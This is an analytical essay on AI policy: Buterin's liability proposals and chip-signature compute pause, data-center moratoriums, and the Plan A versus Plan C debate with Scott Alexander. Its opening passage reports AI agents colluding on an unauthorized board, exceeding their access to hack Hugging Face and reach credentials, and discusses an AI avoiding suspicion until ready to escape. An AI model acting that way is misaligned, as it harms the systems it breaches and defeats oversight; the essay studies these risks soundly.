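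Detection didn't prevent the damage. The agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, and moved through several of the company's systems over a weekend before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models. An AI trying to do something irreversible might have needed less than a weekend.

The agents' cooperation supports Finnveden's concern about collusion. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by METR, an independent research institute, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack directly. But the agents all came from one company, so the incident doesn't show that AIs from rival developers would cooperate. They were also trying to get past a hacking evaluation, not to seize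 power.

Outsiders still know little about why OpenAI took so long. It asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes most of the two months in which the agents were learning to communicate, and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognize its own agents' work.

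None of this tests a defense against superintelligence. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and those failures helped produce activity that monitoring can detect. In Barten and Martin's terms, the incident looks more like a clumsy version of the fast route, with agents that left the laboratory early and had no long-term plan. An AI on the slow route would do useful work and avoid suspicion until it was ready. A record of detected attacks also can't show how often an AI has gone unnoticed.

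## Slowing dangerous development through liability and a compute pause

Most of the defenses Buterin recommends take years to install. Safety advocates told him this would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that AGI looked about three years off, and superintelligence another three. They argued that on this schedule people also have to slow down the dangerous technology, which means regulations that will upset powerful people. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In January 2025 he conceded that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing development, only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then described the measures he would support if the risk was high and perhaps only five years remained.

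Some researchers already consider five years a generous estimate. After METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI is accelerating AI research, many people brought their forecasts forward. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people have overreacted, and tells his readers to be ready for things to look mostly normal in 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,300 AI company employees, including senior people at all the major Western companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI.

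If the short forecasts are right, the objection holds even for someone fully confident in d/acc's defenses, because many of them, such as better ventilation, would arrive too late.

### Why Buterin distrusts most AI rules

California's SB 1047 would have made developers test a model before release if it cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune. It would also have made them liable if they took too little care. Buterin had not seen the bill as a threat to open source, but he later thought lawmakers had "overfitted" it to the AI of the moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained V3, a model he considered as good as the leading ones, for $6 million. OpenAI's o1 got some of its ability from extra computation while it answered questions, which training cost doesn't include.

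He also thinks that if a superintelligent AI causes a disaster, the people responsible will most likely be in the military. Armed forces have taken frightening risks with biology over the past half-century, and they are adopting AI quickly. A government that passes a safety law will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with the military.

Buterin looked for regulations that would still make sense after the technology changed and that would leave less room for exemptions.

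### Who would pay for the damage

Under liability rules, people who are harmed can sue whoever the law holds responsible. These rules don't require anyone to predict which kind of model will be dangerous, so Buterin expects them to stay useful longer than a cost threshold. Their effect on open models would depend on whom victims can sue.

Buterin thinks making users liable creates the best incentives. Users decide what to do with a model, so if they may have to pay for damage, they will want an AI that follows their instructions closely. He hopes this would push developers to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of self-sustaining agents. User liability would also have little effect on publishers of open weights. A hospital would be responsible for what it did with a model whether it downloaded the weights or paid for a hosted service, and the developer would have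 no new reason to keep its weights secret, check users' identities or block whole regions of the world.

User liability is hard to enforce when the user is poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that don't expose their customers to lawsuits. This is a good answer for accidents at ordinary businesses, but not for terrorists, who aren't deterred by the threat of being sued and are among the users who most worry opponents of open weights.

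A deployer is a company that runs a model as a service for others. It can monitor requests and usually has money, so it is reasonable to hold it liable, even when it rents out an open model that somebody else trained. But when someone runs the weights at home, there is no deployer to hold liable. Buterin considers this manageable because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. If they turn out to be open, he says, deployer liability won't be very useful but won't do much harm either. Safety advocates are unlikely to find that reassuring, since they most want protection when powerful models are open.

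Developer liability is the form of liability that is hardest on openness. A company that has published its weights could remain liable for copies it can't change, including those fine-tuned to remove refusals. Buterin thinks that having to fine-tune a model first slows misuse a little. He would also tie a developer's duties to how much control it has. He compares this to a tax, under which people may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use 20 percent of that control for society's purposes.

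This principle may be too generous to open models, because a developer with a risky model could escape most of its duties by publishing it. But the developer controlled the decision to publish, so a court could ask whether that decision was careless given what the developer's own tests had found. Buterin doesn't suggest this test, but it would fit his principle and remove the incentive for reckless release.

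In the proposal closest to d/acc, Buterin suggests that the owner or operator of servers or laboratory machines could be liable if an AI takes them over and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would apply whether the model was open or closed. It would give owners everywhere a reason to secure their systems, which is already a goal of d/acc.

The incentive is weaker for owners with few assets. Suppose a laboratory can spend $200,000 a year on security to cut the yearly chance of such a takeover from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. This pays off if a takeover would cost the laboratory more than about $13 million in damages. But if everything it owns is worth $5 million, it can't lose more than that, and the extra security saves it only $75,000 a year on average. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer liable for the full amount would insist on better security.

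This rule can also punish a victim. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so any of the other rules would have applied to it. Had those agents used Hugging Face's computers to cause a catastrophe elsewhere, Hugging Face might have owed damages too. Lawmakers could protect owners who take reasonable care, but courts would struggle to define that standard when attackers improve every few months.

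No form of liability works well when the damage exceeds everything the defendant owns, and if an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This requires near misses that a court can recognize. Buterin admits that liability also can't reach militaries, and he warns against applying it everywhere because small inventors benefit from working without fear of lawsuits.

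### A weekly signature for AI chips

If liability seemed too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years to give people time to prepare. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way to enforce a pause is to make owners register their hardware and verify its location. In a more advanced method he describes, manufacturers would put a small trusted chip inside every new industrial AI processor.

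The chip would let the processor run only if it received three digital signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no ties to a military. The signatures are codes that only these bodies can produce but any chip can check.

The signed message doesn't name a particular device, so anyone with this week's signatures can use them on any processor. The three bodies therefore can't authorize one country's data centers without authorizing everybody's. They might still try to pass the signatures secretly to a favored army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where everyone could get them.

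This is his answer to military exemptions. When officials enforce a shutdown by law, they can grant exceptions to individual users, and the armed forces will be among the first to ask. These signatures prevent that because any exception would apply to everybody.

Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin wants to avoid kill switches in people's laptops and harsh measures against small countries, and he can allow these exceptions because he aims to cut 90 to 99 percent of computing power, not all of it. He also expects people to resist any attempt to extend the scheme to their own devices, because having to go online every week would be a nuisance.

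The scheme could take up to a week to stop processors in an emergency, because a processor that had just received its weekly signatures would run until they expired. That is longer than the entire attack on Hugging Face, which lasted five days. Daily signatures would stop processors sooner, but an ordinary network failure would then be more likely to shut down a hospital's or a bank's AI.

### How far hardware verification has come

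Nvidia's data-center processors have been able to prove their identity with a built-in secret key since the H100, which went on sale in 2022. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in, partly by timing messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply comes back over fiber within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

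Location checks help to catch smugglers, but they don't show what a chip is computing or let anyone stop it. Nvidia strongly opposes adding a kill switch. The company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) calls such switches a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers would hesitate to buy a chip that others could turn off. The security concern is still serious, because a hacker who broke into the signing system could stop most of the world's AI.

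The lock would also have to resist tampering by the hardware's owners. A government with thousands of processors can take some apart and look for a way around the chip. Buterin proposes random inspections, which might catch this in known data centers but not in secret ones.

The biggest obstacle may be the processors that people already own, which have no such chip. Suppose the world's AI computing power triples every year, every new processor has the chip, and no old processor retires. Processors without the chip would then make up 10 percent of the total after about 2.1 years and 1 percent after about 4.2 years. If manufacturers started adding the chip in 2027, a 90 percent cut in computing power would become possible in 2029, which is too late if Kokotajlo's baseline is right. Mowshowitz notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that better verification would also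 help with Plan A, the negotiated international slowdown.

### How much time a cut would gain

Let k be the factor by which the signers cut computing power, and g the factor by which it normally grows each year. The cut sets developers back by this many years of growth:

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. The second column of the table assumes a factor of five. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If this efficiency triples every year, which is close to another Epoch estimate, the same formula with g = 3 gives the time developers would need to make up the loss through better methods alone.

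| Size of the cut | Growth undone, at 5 times a year | Time for efficiency gains of 3 times a year to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent (10 times less) | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 99 percent (100 times less) | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |

These figures assume that growth rates stay constant, the cut affects every developer equally, and researchers keep finding efficiencies at the usual pace. The last assumption is doubtful because researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a pause would probably delay developers for longer than the table shows. But the delay could be much shorter if someone combined the remaining hardware into one project. A training run that used 5 percent of the world's computing power before the pause would still fit within the 10 percent left after the smaller cut.

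Buterin uses DeepSeek V3 to show that rules based on cost go out of date, but the example also weakens the case for limiting hardware. If a good team can achieve that much with so little hardware, a limit will be less effective. He replies that quality has depended heavily on computing power across several generations of AI, especially in the early versions of a new approach. He also considers a shorter emergency in which people are already fighting a runaway AI, and reducing its computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide who wins.

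Ending a pause would also be dangerous. If a pause lasted two years and algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, the same hardware could do nine times as much when it restarted, and developers would get all of that capacity at once. Because the signatures apply to every device, the signers couldn't test the effects by restarting a few data centers first. They could sign for one week in ten and then gradually more often, though Buterin doesn't discuss this, and the interruptions would seriously disrupt anyone who depended on the hardware.

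### Who holds the keys

Any of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which makes a pause more likely in a real emergency. If each body independently had a 50 percent chance of recognizing the danger and refusing, at least one would refuse 87.5 percent of the time. If two signatures were enough to keep the processors running, at least two bodies would have to refuse, which would happen only 50 percent of the time.

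The same veto makes false alarms more common. If each body mistakenly fails to sign one week in a thousand, the chance of an accidental shutdown in a given year is about 14 percent. If only two of the three signatures were required, the chance would be about 0.02 percent. People will prefer Buterin's rule if they fear a runaway AI more than damage to the economy, and the two-signature rule otherwise. Buterin's rule also gives more power to a blackmailer, who needs to control only one body to force a shutdown.

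Verdon's objection that any brake concentrates power therefore has some merit. But Buterin has limited what the signers can do with that power. They can stop everyone's AI, but they can't start the monopoly he fears by running their own while everyone else's is off.

In June 2026 the US government used a more selective power, export controls, to block Anthropic's Claude Fable. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, compared the government's conduct to a "clown show" but welcomed the precedent because it proved that a government can stop an AI model. His interviewer, Prakash Narayanan, replied that such regulation looks selective and almost vengeful, and called it "a little bit of a small tyranny". With Buterin's signatures, a government could not punish one company this way without also shutting down the rest of the industry, including its own army's suppliers.

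The scheme is more vulnerable at the manufacturing stage. If the manufacturer of the trusted chip, or its government, secretly kept a way around the lock, a pause would leave it with the only large AI systems still running, which is the kind of monopoly the measure is meant to prevent. To rule this out, every major power would need to be able to verify the chips, which is much harder than verifying software.

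Buterin wants the same limits for everybody. He criticizes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for proposing that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept a cap on its hardware. He thinks this risks combining the dangers of a race with those of centralization. Equal limits should be easier for a rival to accept, but each power would have to give up the chance of a decisive lead.

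Somebody also has to decide when to stop signing. The Israeli news site Srugim reports in *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* that Buterin proposed settling the conditions in advance, in an appeal to Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their platforms to promote international agreements on AI. Development would continue as usual until a pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI triggered a temporary halt. Everyone can see a pandemic, but by then much of the harm has happened. Signs of lost control may come sooner, but the people who could see them first usually work for the developer, and even the developer can be slow to notice, as OpenAI was with the attack on Hugging Face.

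### Open models during a pause

A pause would shut down industrial servers, but people would keep any weights they had already downloaded. The largest open models need those servers, so most of their users would lose access to them, along with closed models. Models small enough for a laptop would keep working. Buterin would count this as an advantage, since he sees small open models as a hedge against central control. But a criminal could keep using a small model with its refusals removed while a hospital lost the larger one that protected its network. Defenders would also have less AI to help them find software flaws and write proofs during the years the pause was supposed to give them.

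Buterin calls liability and the pause stopgaps because he expects laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. This estimate is more plausible for running a model than for training one. Suppose that each year AI methods become three times as efficient and laptops become 1.4 times as fast. After five years, a laptop could do about 1,300 times as much. If one data-center processor does the work of 50 of today's laptops, a server with eight processors does the work of 400, so a laptop could match it within five years. A training cluster with 100,000 processors does the work of 5 million laptops, far more than a 1,300-fold gain could match.

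The exemption for consumer hardware is therefore fairly safe against somebody who wants to train a superintelligence at home, but much less safe against somebody who wants to run a dangerous model that a developer has already published. Although a pause can delay abilities that no AI has yet, it can't do much about the spread of existing ones, because programmers can keep making published models more efficient. The five years for a published model start when it first appears and keep running during a pause. If a two-year pause starts one year after the model appears, defenders have only two years left when it ends.

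The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, includes an emergency shutdown power, and its full licensing rules cover only companies with very large revenue and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz wrote that the first analysis he came across still rejected the bill, because a regulator could later move the thresholds and restrict open models. He replied that no law can both guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model under all circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks.

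Buterin tries to avoid this choice by proposing to regulate hardware and put liability mainly on users and owners instead of publishers. That could work for a model nobody has trained yet. But if anybody can already run the model on a laptop, Mowshowitz is right unless the defenses are good enough, and Buterin wants the extra time to build them.

### Moratoriums on data centers

American politicians have taken up a simpler way to slow AI, which is to stop building data centers. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large ones. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* reports that Buterin objected, saying it would be better to treat huge data centers differently from small ones and to have a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent.

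He became more sympathetic to limiting compute during 2026. Coinlive reported that early in the year he was open to what he called "anti-data-center populism" and thought that limiting the supply of industrial hardware could be a practical, non-dystopian way to delay AGI. He said that blocking data centers only in densely populated areas would make little difference, but that any major change needs a first step. He thought it feasible to cut computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 if chip technology stood still. Relative to a future in which chips keep improving, the cut could reach a factor of 100 to 10,000.

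Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez then proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would ban the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from Sanders's office, Ocasio-Cortez mentions existential harm, but also surveillance, deepfakes and higher electricity bills. In July, according to Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026), New York became the first state to pause construction. The pause lasts one year and applies only to data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and a "yes" vote on 28 of them would limit building, according to *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances,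 2026).

Five days later, Buterin defended the movement on X without relying on what he called "doomer arguments". He wrote that a slowdown in the growth of computing power "seems quite net good" and gave three reasons. The delay would be short, because better algorithms would let today's data centers do in four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. People need the time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological threats. And slowing AI by a year would delay science by much less than a year, because research depends on many other things.

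Buterin's figures for the delay are plausible. If computing power and efficiency each triple every year, together they improve AI by a factor of 81 in two years. Efficiency alone would take four years to do the same. If computing power grew fivefold each year instead, efficiency alone would take almost five years to match two years of combined progress. He gives no figure for how much science would slow down. An accelerationist like Andreessen, who counts every delay in lives, would attack that omission. Buterin's claim about science is most convincing for medicine, where a clinical trial can take years however quickly the drug was designed.

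A moratorium on new data centers doesn't require trusted chips or an international body that holds the keys to them. Voters can impose one locally, which fits Buterin's preference for decentralized power better than his own pause does. But existing data centers would keep running, so a moratorium would not stop an AI that began to escape human control. Owners could also replace old processors with faster ones, and developers could build in another state or country.

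## Who should build the most powerful systems, and whether to release them

A moratorium on data centers slows both careful and careless developers in its territory, but many people in the safety camp would rather have the careful ones stay ahead. In the autumn of 2026, Buterin argued about this with the writer Scott Alexander. The argument led Buterin to questions that d/acc had barely addressed: who may build the most powerful AI, who can stop them, and who gets the weights.

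### Alexander's case for keeping a lead

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, sorts plans for surviving superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment, to make humans more intelligent, or to strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Plan C is for a world where nobody secures such a pause and companies keep racing. It has four steps:

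1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their AI is almost superintelligent, they agree among themselves to stop making it more capable.
3. They "burn the lead", which means spending all of it on alignment research.
4. They release the AI, which they hope is now aligned, just before a less careful rival catches up.

The size of the lead determines how much time there is for alignment research. One careful company might be six months ahead of everyone else, while two might share a lead of only two months. The companies wait until the last moment to stop so that alignment researchers can get help from very advanced AIs. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race goes on.

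He still prefers Plan A. Until about 2023, he writes, most safety advocates thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT alerted the public, but that they have now gone too far. Newer members of the movement don't know that anyone ever took Plan C seriously, and some suspect it is an accelerationist plot.

He argues against a view he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he defines it, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals won't. Its employees should quit, even those who work on alignment, and a country that understands the danger should restrict AI even if other countries race on. He objects that SURA includes no plan in case the race continues. By then the careful companies would have given up both the lead and the researchers that Plan C needs.

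A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Let a be the chance of a global pause, S_A the chance that humanity survives with one, and S_C the chance that it survives without one. Suppose that a campaign for unilateral stopping lowers S_C to S′_C. The campaign is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause by more than:

$$\Delta a = \frac{(1-a)\,(S_C - S'_C)}{S_A - S'_C}$$

Suppose a, the chance of a pause, is 20 percent and S_A is 90 percent. An optimist about Plan C might think the campaign lowers S_C from 70 to 60 percent. To break even, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by 27 points, to 47 percent, which is a lot to expect from resignations and speeches. A pessimist might think it lowers S_C from 10 to 8 percent, in which case a gain of 2 points is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people with the same values can reach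 opposite conclusions about quitting.

Alexander is an optimist. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and said that Plan C had a better than 90 percent chance of working if executed very well. He explained that the risk in that case should be a little less than half his usual figure. That would be about 12 percent, so his estimate of success should be slightly below 90 percent.

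### Why others would stop now

Mowshowitz answered two days later. He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that people should work for a global pause and also prepare for its failure. But he doubts that S′_C is lower than S_C. He thinks an extreme form of SURA could damage Plan C, while a reasonable amount of quitting and protest would probably help both plans. If he is right, the campaign doesn't have to raise the chance of a pause to be worthwhile. A public resignation could frighten a company into spending more on alignment, but it could also remove the one person who would have done that work well, so the effect probably varies by case.

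He also objects on moral grounds. He doesn't believe that rules always outweigh consequences, but he thinks most moral rules would forbid building something that might kill everyone. If someone weighs the consequences and decides to build it anyway, he asks only that they not pretend it is innocent. He flatly rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it if they didn't.

Mowshowitz is unsure how likely Plan C is to succeed and sees several ways it could fail. The alignment methods may not work. They may work in principle, but the companies may apply them badly, judging by their present conduct. Or the companies may succeed and still have no good idea what to do with an obedient superintelligence. He returned to this last problem in December, writing that there would be very strong pressure to hand the future over to AI, and that every known alternative looks even worse once a superintelligence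 exists. Plan C ends with the release of the AI, so it doesn't address this problem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Alexander posted his essay, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He thought a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory was working toward superintelligence.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had criticized a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which a leading company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if its rivals don't stop too. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else.

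Such a pause limits what the company can lose. If it is six months ahead and pauses for two, it still has a four-month lead when it resumes, and it has done two extra months of alignment work. The company uses part of its lead earlier than it would under Plan C. Alexander would object that its researchers have weaker AIs to help them during an early pause, and Irving could reply that pausing early at least has a chance of persuading others.

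Alexander would like companies to promise to stop if their competitors do. Irving doubts this is simpler than stopping unconditionally. A conditional promise requires a company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and he says companies tend not to act on such evidence. His own plan has a similar difficulty, because a company would need the same kind of evidence to decide when to resume.

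### Whether companies would spend their lead

Plan C requires executives to stop when their company is more profitable than ever. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that the winner of the race won't have much of a lead and won't slow down alone to reduce the risk. Either would undermine Plan C, which needs a company that has a substantial lead and is willing to give it up.

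Somebody has to make sure the companies keep to the plan, and Alexander's follow-up essay on Astral Codex Ten, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, suggests that their staff could do it. American law protects two or more workers who act together over workplace conditions, even without a recognized union. Leading AI researchers are also very hard to replace, so he thinks an employer would negotiate with a dozen of them whatever the law required.

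In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to adopt a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise get there first. The researchers ask an employee group at Anthropic whether it would strike if its company tried this. If it would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will race ahead. He hopes such groups could even start a pause agreement that governments would later adopt. He admits that this may be on the edge of what antitrust law allows, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the system. He also thinks AI could start to replace the researchers as soon as 2027, so they may not have this power for long.

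Governments could also stop a company that refused to stop itself, but Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal law that would make this very difficult. The Commerce Secretary would have to take a detailed case to one court in Washington, show that the danger was imminent, and prove that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and each renewal would require proving the whole case again. To keep a company stopped for six months, about as long as the lead Alexander hopes for, the government would have to win four times in a row. The White House would keep other tools, such as export controls. Still, Anthropic is the company most often cast as the hero of Plan C, and its proposal to make itself hard to stop is a good reason not to rely on its intentions alone.

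### Buterin's reply

Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He claims only medium confidence in his views and thinks anyone with more confidence about where AI is heading is "totally crazy". He compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander's version is wise and careful in tone, but says both give the same advice: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good people, so we should hurry to build it before the bad people do.

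Buterin judges the plan by Alexander's own ethics. In his 2010s essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander wrote that logical argument works better for people who are right than for those who are wrong. He wrote that violence and rhetoric work equally well for both, so anyone who relies on them can win only by luck. Buterin connects this with the golden rule and Kant's ethics, under which people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A lead in AI fails this test because it is as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else.

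What would happen if every laboratory adopted Plan C? A lead is relative, so three rivals can't all be six months ahead of one another. Each would speed up to protect the time it wanted for alignment, and all of them would probably end up with less. EconoTimes reports Buterin's prediction that laboratories calling themselves safety-focused would start to treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat. (The report also has them pushing for a worldwide halt and later sharing out the gains, neither of which is part of Plan C as Alexander defines it.)

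The result of this test depends on how one describes the plan. If the rule is "get ahead of everyone you distrust", universal adoption produces a race. But under Alexander's rule, careful companies also pause together. If every company were careful and joined them, Plan C would become a global pause. He also recommends the plan only if a negotiated pause fails, so he could answer that it responds to a race that other people insist on having.

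Buterin's stronger point is about who decides which companies count as careful. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have shifted from favoring large coalitions to favoring small ones, and he blames this shift for both the crude and the refined versions of the plan. A Chinese laboratory that worried about alignment would have no obvious way to join. He quotes a podcast that describes the Bitcoin block size war, a dispute over how that network should grow, as a collision between two great ideals, each with sincere believers. He suspects that most human conflicts are like this. If so, a group's certainty that it is the responsible one is poor evidence that others should let it win.

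According to EconoTimes, he also questions the plan's assumptions that alignment is possible, that the AI's abilities can be separated from what makes it safe, and that the leader will stay in control during a frantic race. He expects the pressure to keep a lead to reward secrecy and limit decision-making to executives, their advisers and officials. He presents SURA as one option for people at frontier laboratories who think their work is too dangerous. Quieter options are to move to wholly beneficial work or to leave with dignity.

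Buterin has less to offer on Alexander's hardest problem, which is what to do if there is no global pause and the reckless companies keep going. EconoTimes reports that Buterin wants broader capacity for defense, institutional checks, and more people and countries involved. People who think defense can hold against superintelligence will see this as a real alternative to Plan C, but Alexander presumably won't, since he would be shocked if defenders could hold off attackers even in ordinary hacking.

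### Sympathy for open-weight laboratories

Buterin attributes the dispute over open weights to different expectations of AI. Some people expect a revolution as large as industrialization but don't think it will replace everything humans do. They remember what happened in the 19th century to countries that had not industrialized when their opponents had, so they want to share AI with all of humanity. Others think a superintelligence that could destroy the world may be less than three years away, and they are horrified that people who share this belief are building it at full speed.

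He says he sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and finds it hard to take seriously people who call them "distillation attackers". According to EconoTimes, his reasons are both defensive and political, since without open models whole countries would depend on a few firms. He adds that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the benefits of AI focus on their own countries and contain nothing enforceable elsewhere.

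He also seems more confident than most people that defenders will benefit from AI. According to iProUP, he said in September that he was betting about 90 percent of his net worth that AI would not destroy the security of cryptocurrency and would end up helping defenders. The bet is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that AI will help people protect power stations or defend against viruses, because cryptocurrency software has rich owners who can afford to keep fixing it.

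His sympathy for these laboratories also doesn't necessarily mean he thinks they should publish every model. He had just praised Moonshot for leaving hacking skills out of a model, which suggests that he cares about what a laboratory releases as well as whether it releases anything.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk. He thinks several competing closed companies are much better than one, and that open weights provide additional protection against a monopoly. He wants developers to check AIs using AIs built by other developers. He said, when asked, that he would change his mind if he came to believe that an AI model by itself posed a material risk of extinction.

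Naam's condition is useful because many of his opponents think it is already close to being met. Mowshowitz holds that open frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He and Naam disagree largely about what the next few generations of AI will be able to do. Evidence could eventually settle some of that disagreement, but somebody may already have published the model that provides it by then.

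### The transparent sandbox

Buterin ends his essay by asking what he would do about AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more opposed to open weights, but kept the ethics he learned from Alexander. The ideas that follow are therefore his advice to people who disagree with him, not a policy he has adopted for d/acc.

One of these ideas, reported by EconoTimes, is a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions, making it hard for any single organization to control all of them. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one way to build this would be to divide the layers into consecutive thirds and keep each in a different country. Generating each word fragment would then require all three sites in turn. A thief who broke into one site would get a useless fraction of the weights, and any of the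 three countries could stop the model by switching off its part.

Distance would make this slow but not impractical. If the sites are 5,000 kilometers apart, a signal in optical fiber takes about 75 milliseconds to go around all three. The model could write at most about 13 word fragments a second in any one conversation, which is faster than people read. For an agent that writes 100,000 fragments while working on a problem, the signals alone would take more than two hours. The sites could serve many users at once, so total output need not fall much.

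Training is harder to divide, because it needs constant, heavy communication between processors. If one company trains the model first and splits it afterward, it has held a complete copy, and nobody can prove it deleted every backup. The countries could also secretly pool their parts. The sandbox would not stop a rival from training a similar model elsewhere.

Even so, the idea separates sharing control of a model from distributing copies of it, which people on both sides of the open-weights dispute tend to treat as the same thing. Nobody can take back published copies. With the sandbox, several parties would share control of a single copy, and outsiders could perhaps watch what it does. This would address Buterin's fear of a monopoly and the safety camp's fear of irreversible release. But it would not help a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, or a country that holds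 no part of the weights.

### Plan A as a rival synthesis

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to deal with both catastrophe and concentrated power in *AI 2040*. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a forecast. It rejects backing the least bad company because, even if that company's AI were aligned, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

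Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes how two countries that distrust each other could make such a deal. (He wrote some of the scenario's text, so he is defending Plan C as a fallback for a plan he helped with.) The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of data centers, then move them to licensed sites where each side could inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

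The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and trained the most dangerous military AI it could, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The scenario allows 11 years between the deal and superintelligence, so the margin may be small.

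It could be smaller still because Plan A makes research public. A country that cheated by keeping 1.5 percent of its chips would have about 67 times less computing power than before. If methods become three times as efficient every year, it would make up that loss in a little under four years, and it could copy the improvements from the same publications that let dozens of companies catch up. The estimate could still be right, because an intelligence explosion may need much more computation than a country has today, and progress should be slower under a deal that restrains it.

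The AI Futures Project advocates another deterrent, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power could destroy the other's AI computers. A country that started a race would then risk losing its own. This works best against large, known sites and worst against hidden ones.

Alexander gives reasons not to wait too long. Arms control treaties between America and Russia lasted for decades before they lapsed, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no inspector can find everyone who might be training one. Buterin makes the same point about laptops, and this problem limits both his compute pause and Plan A.

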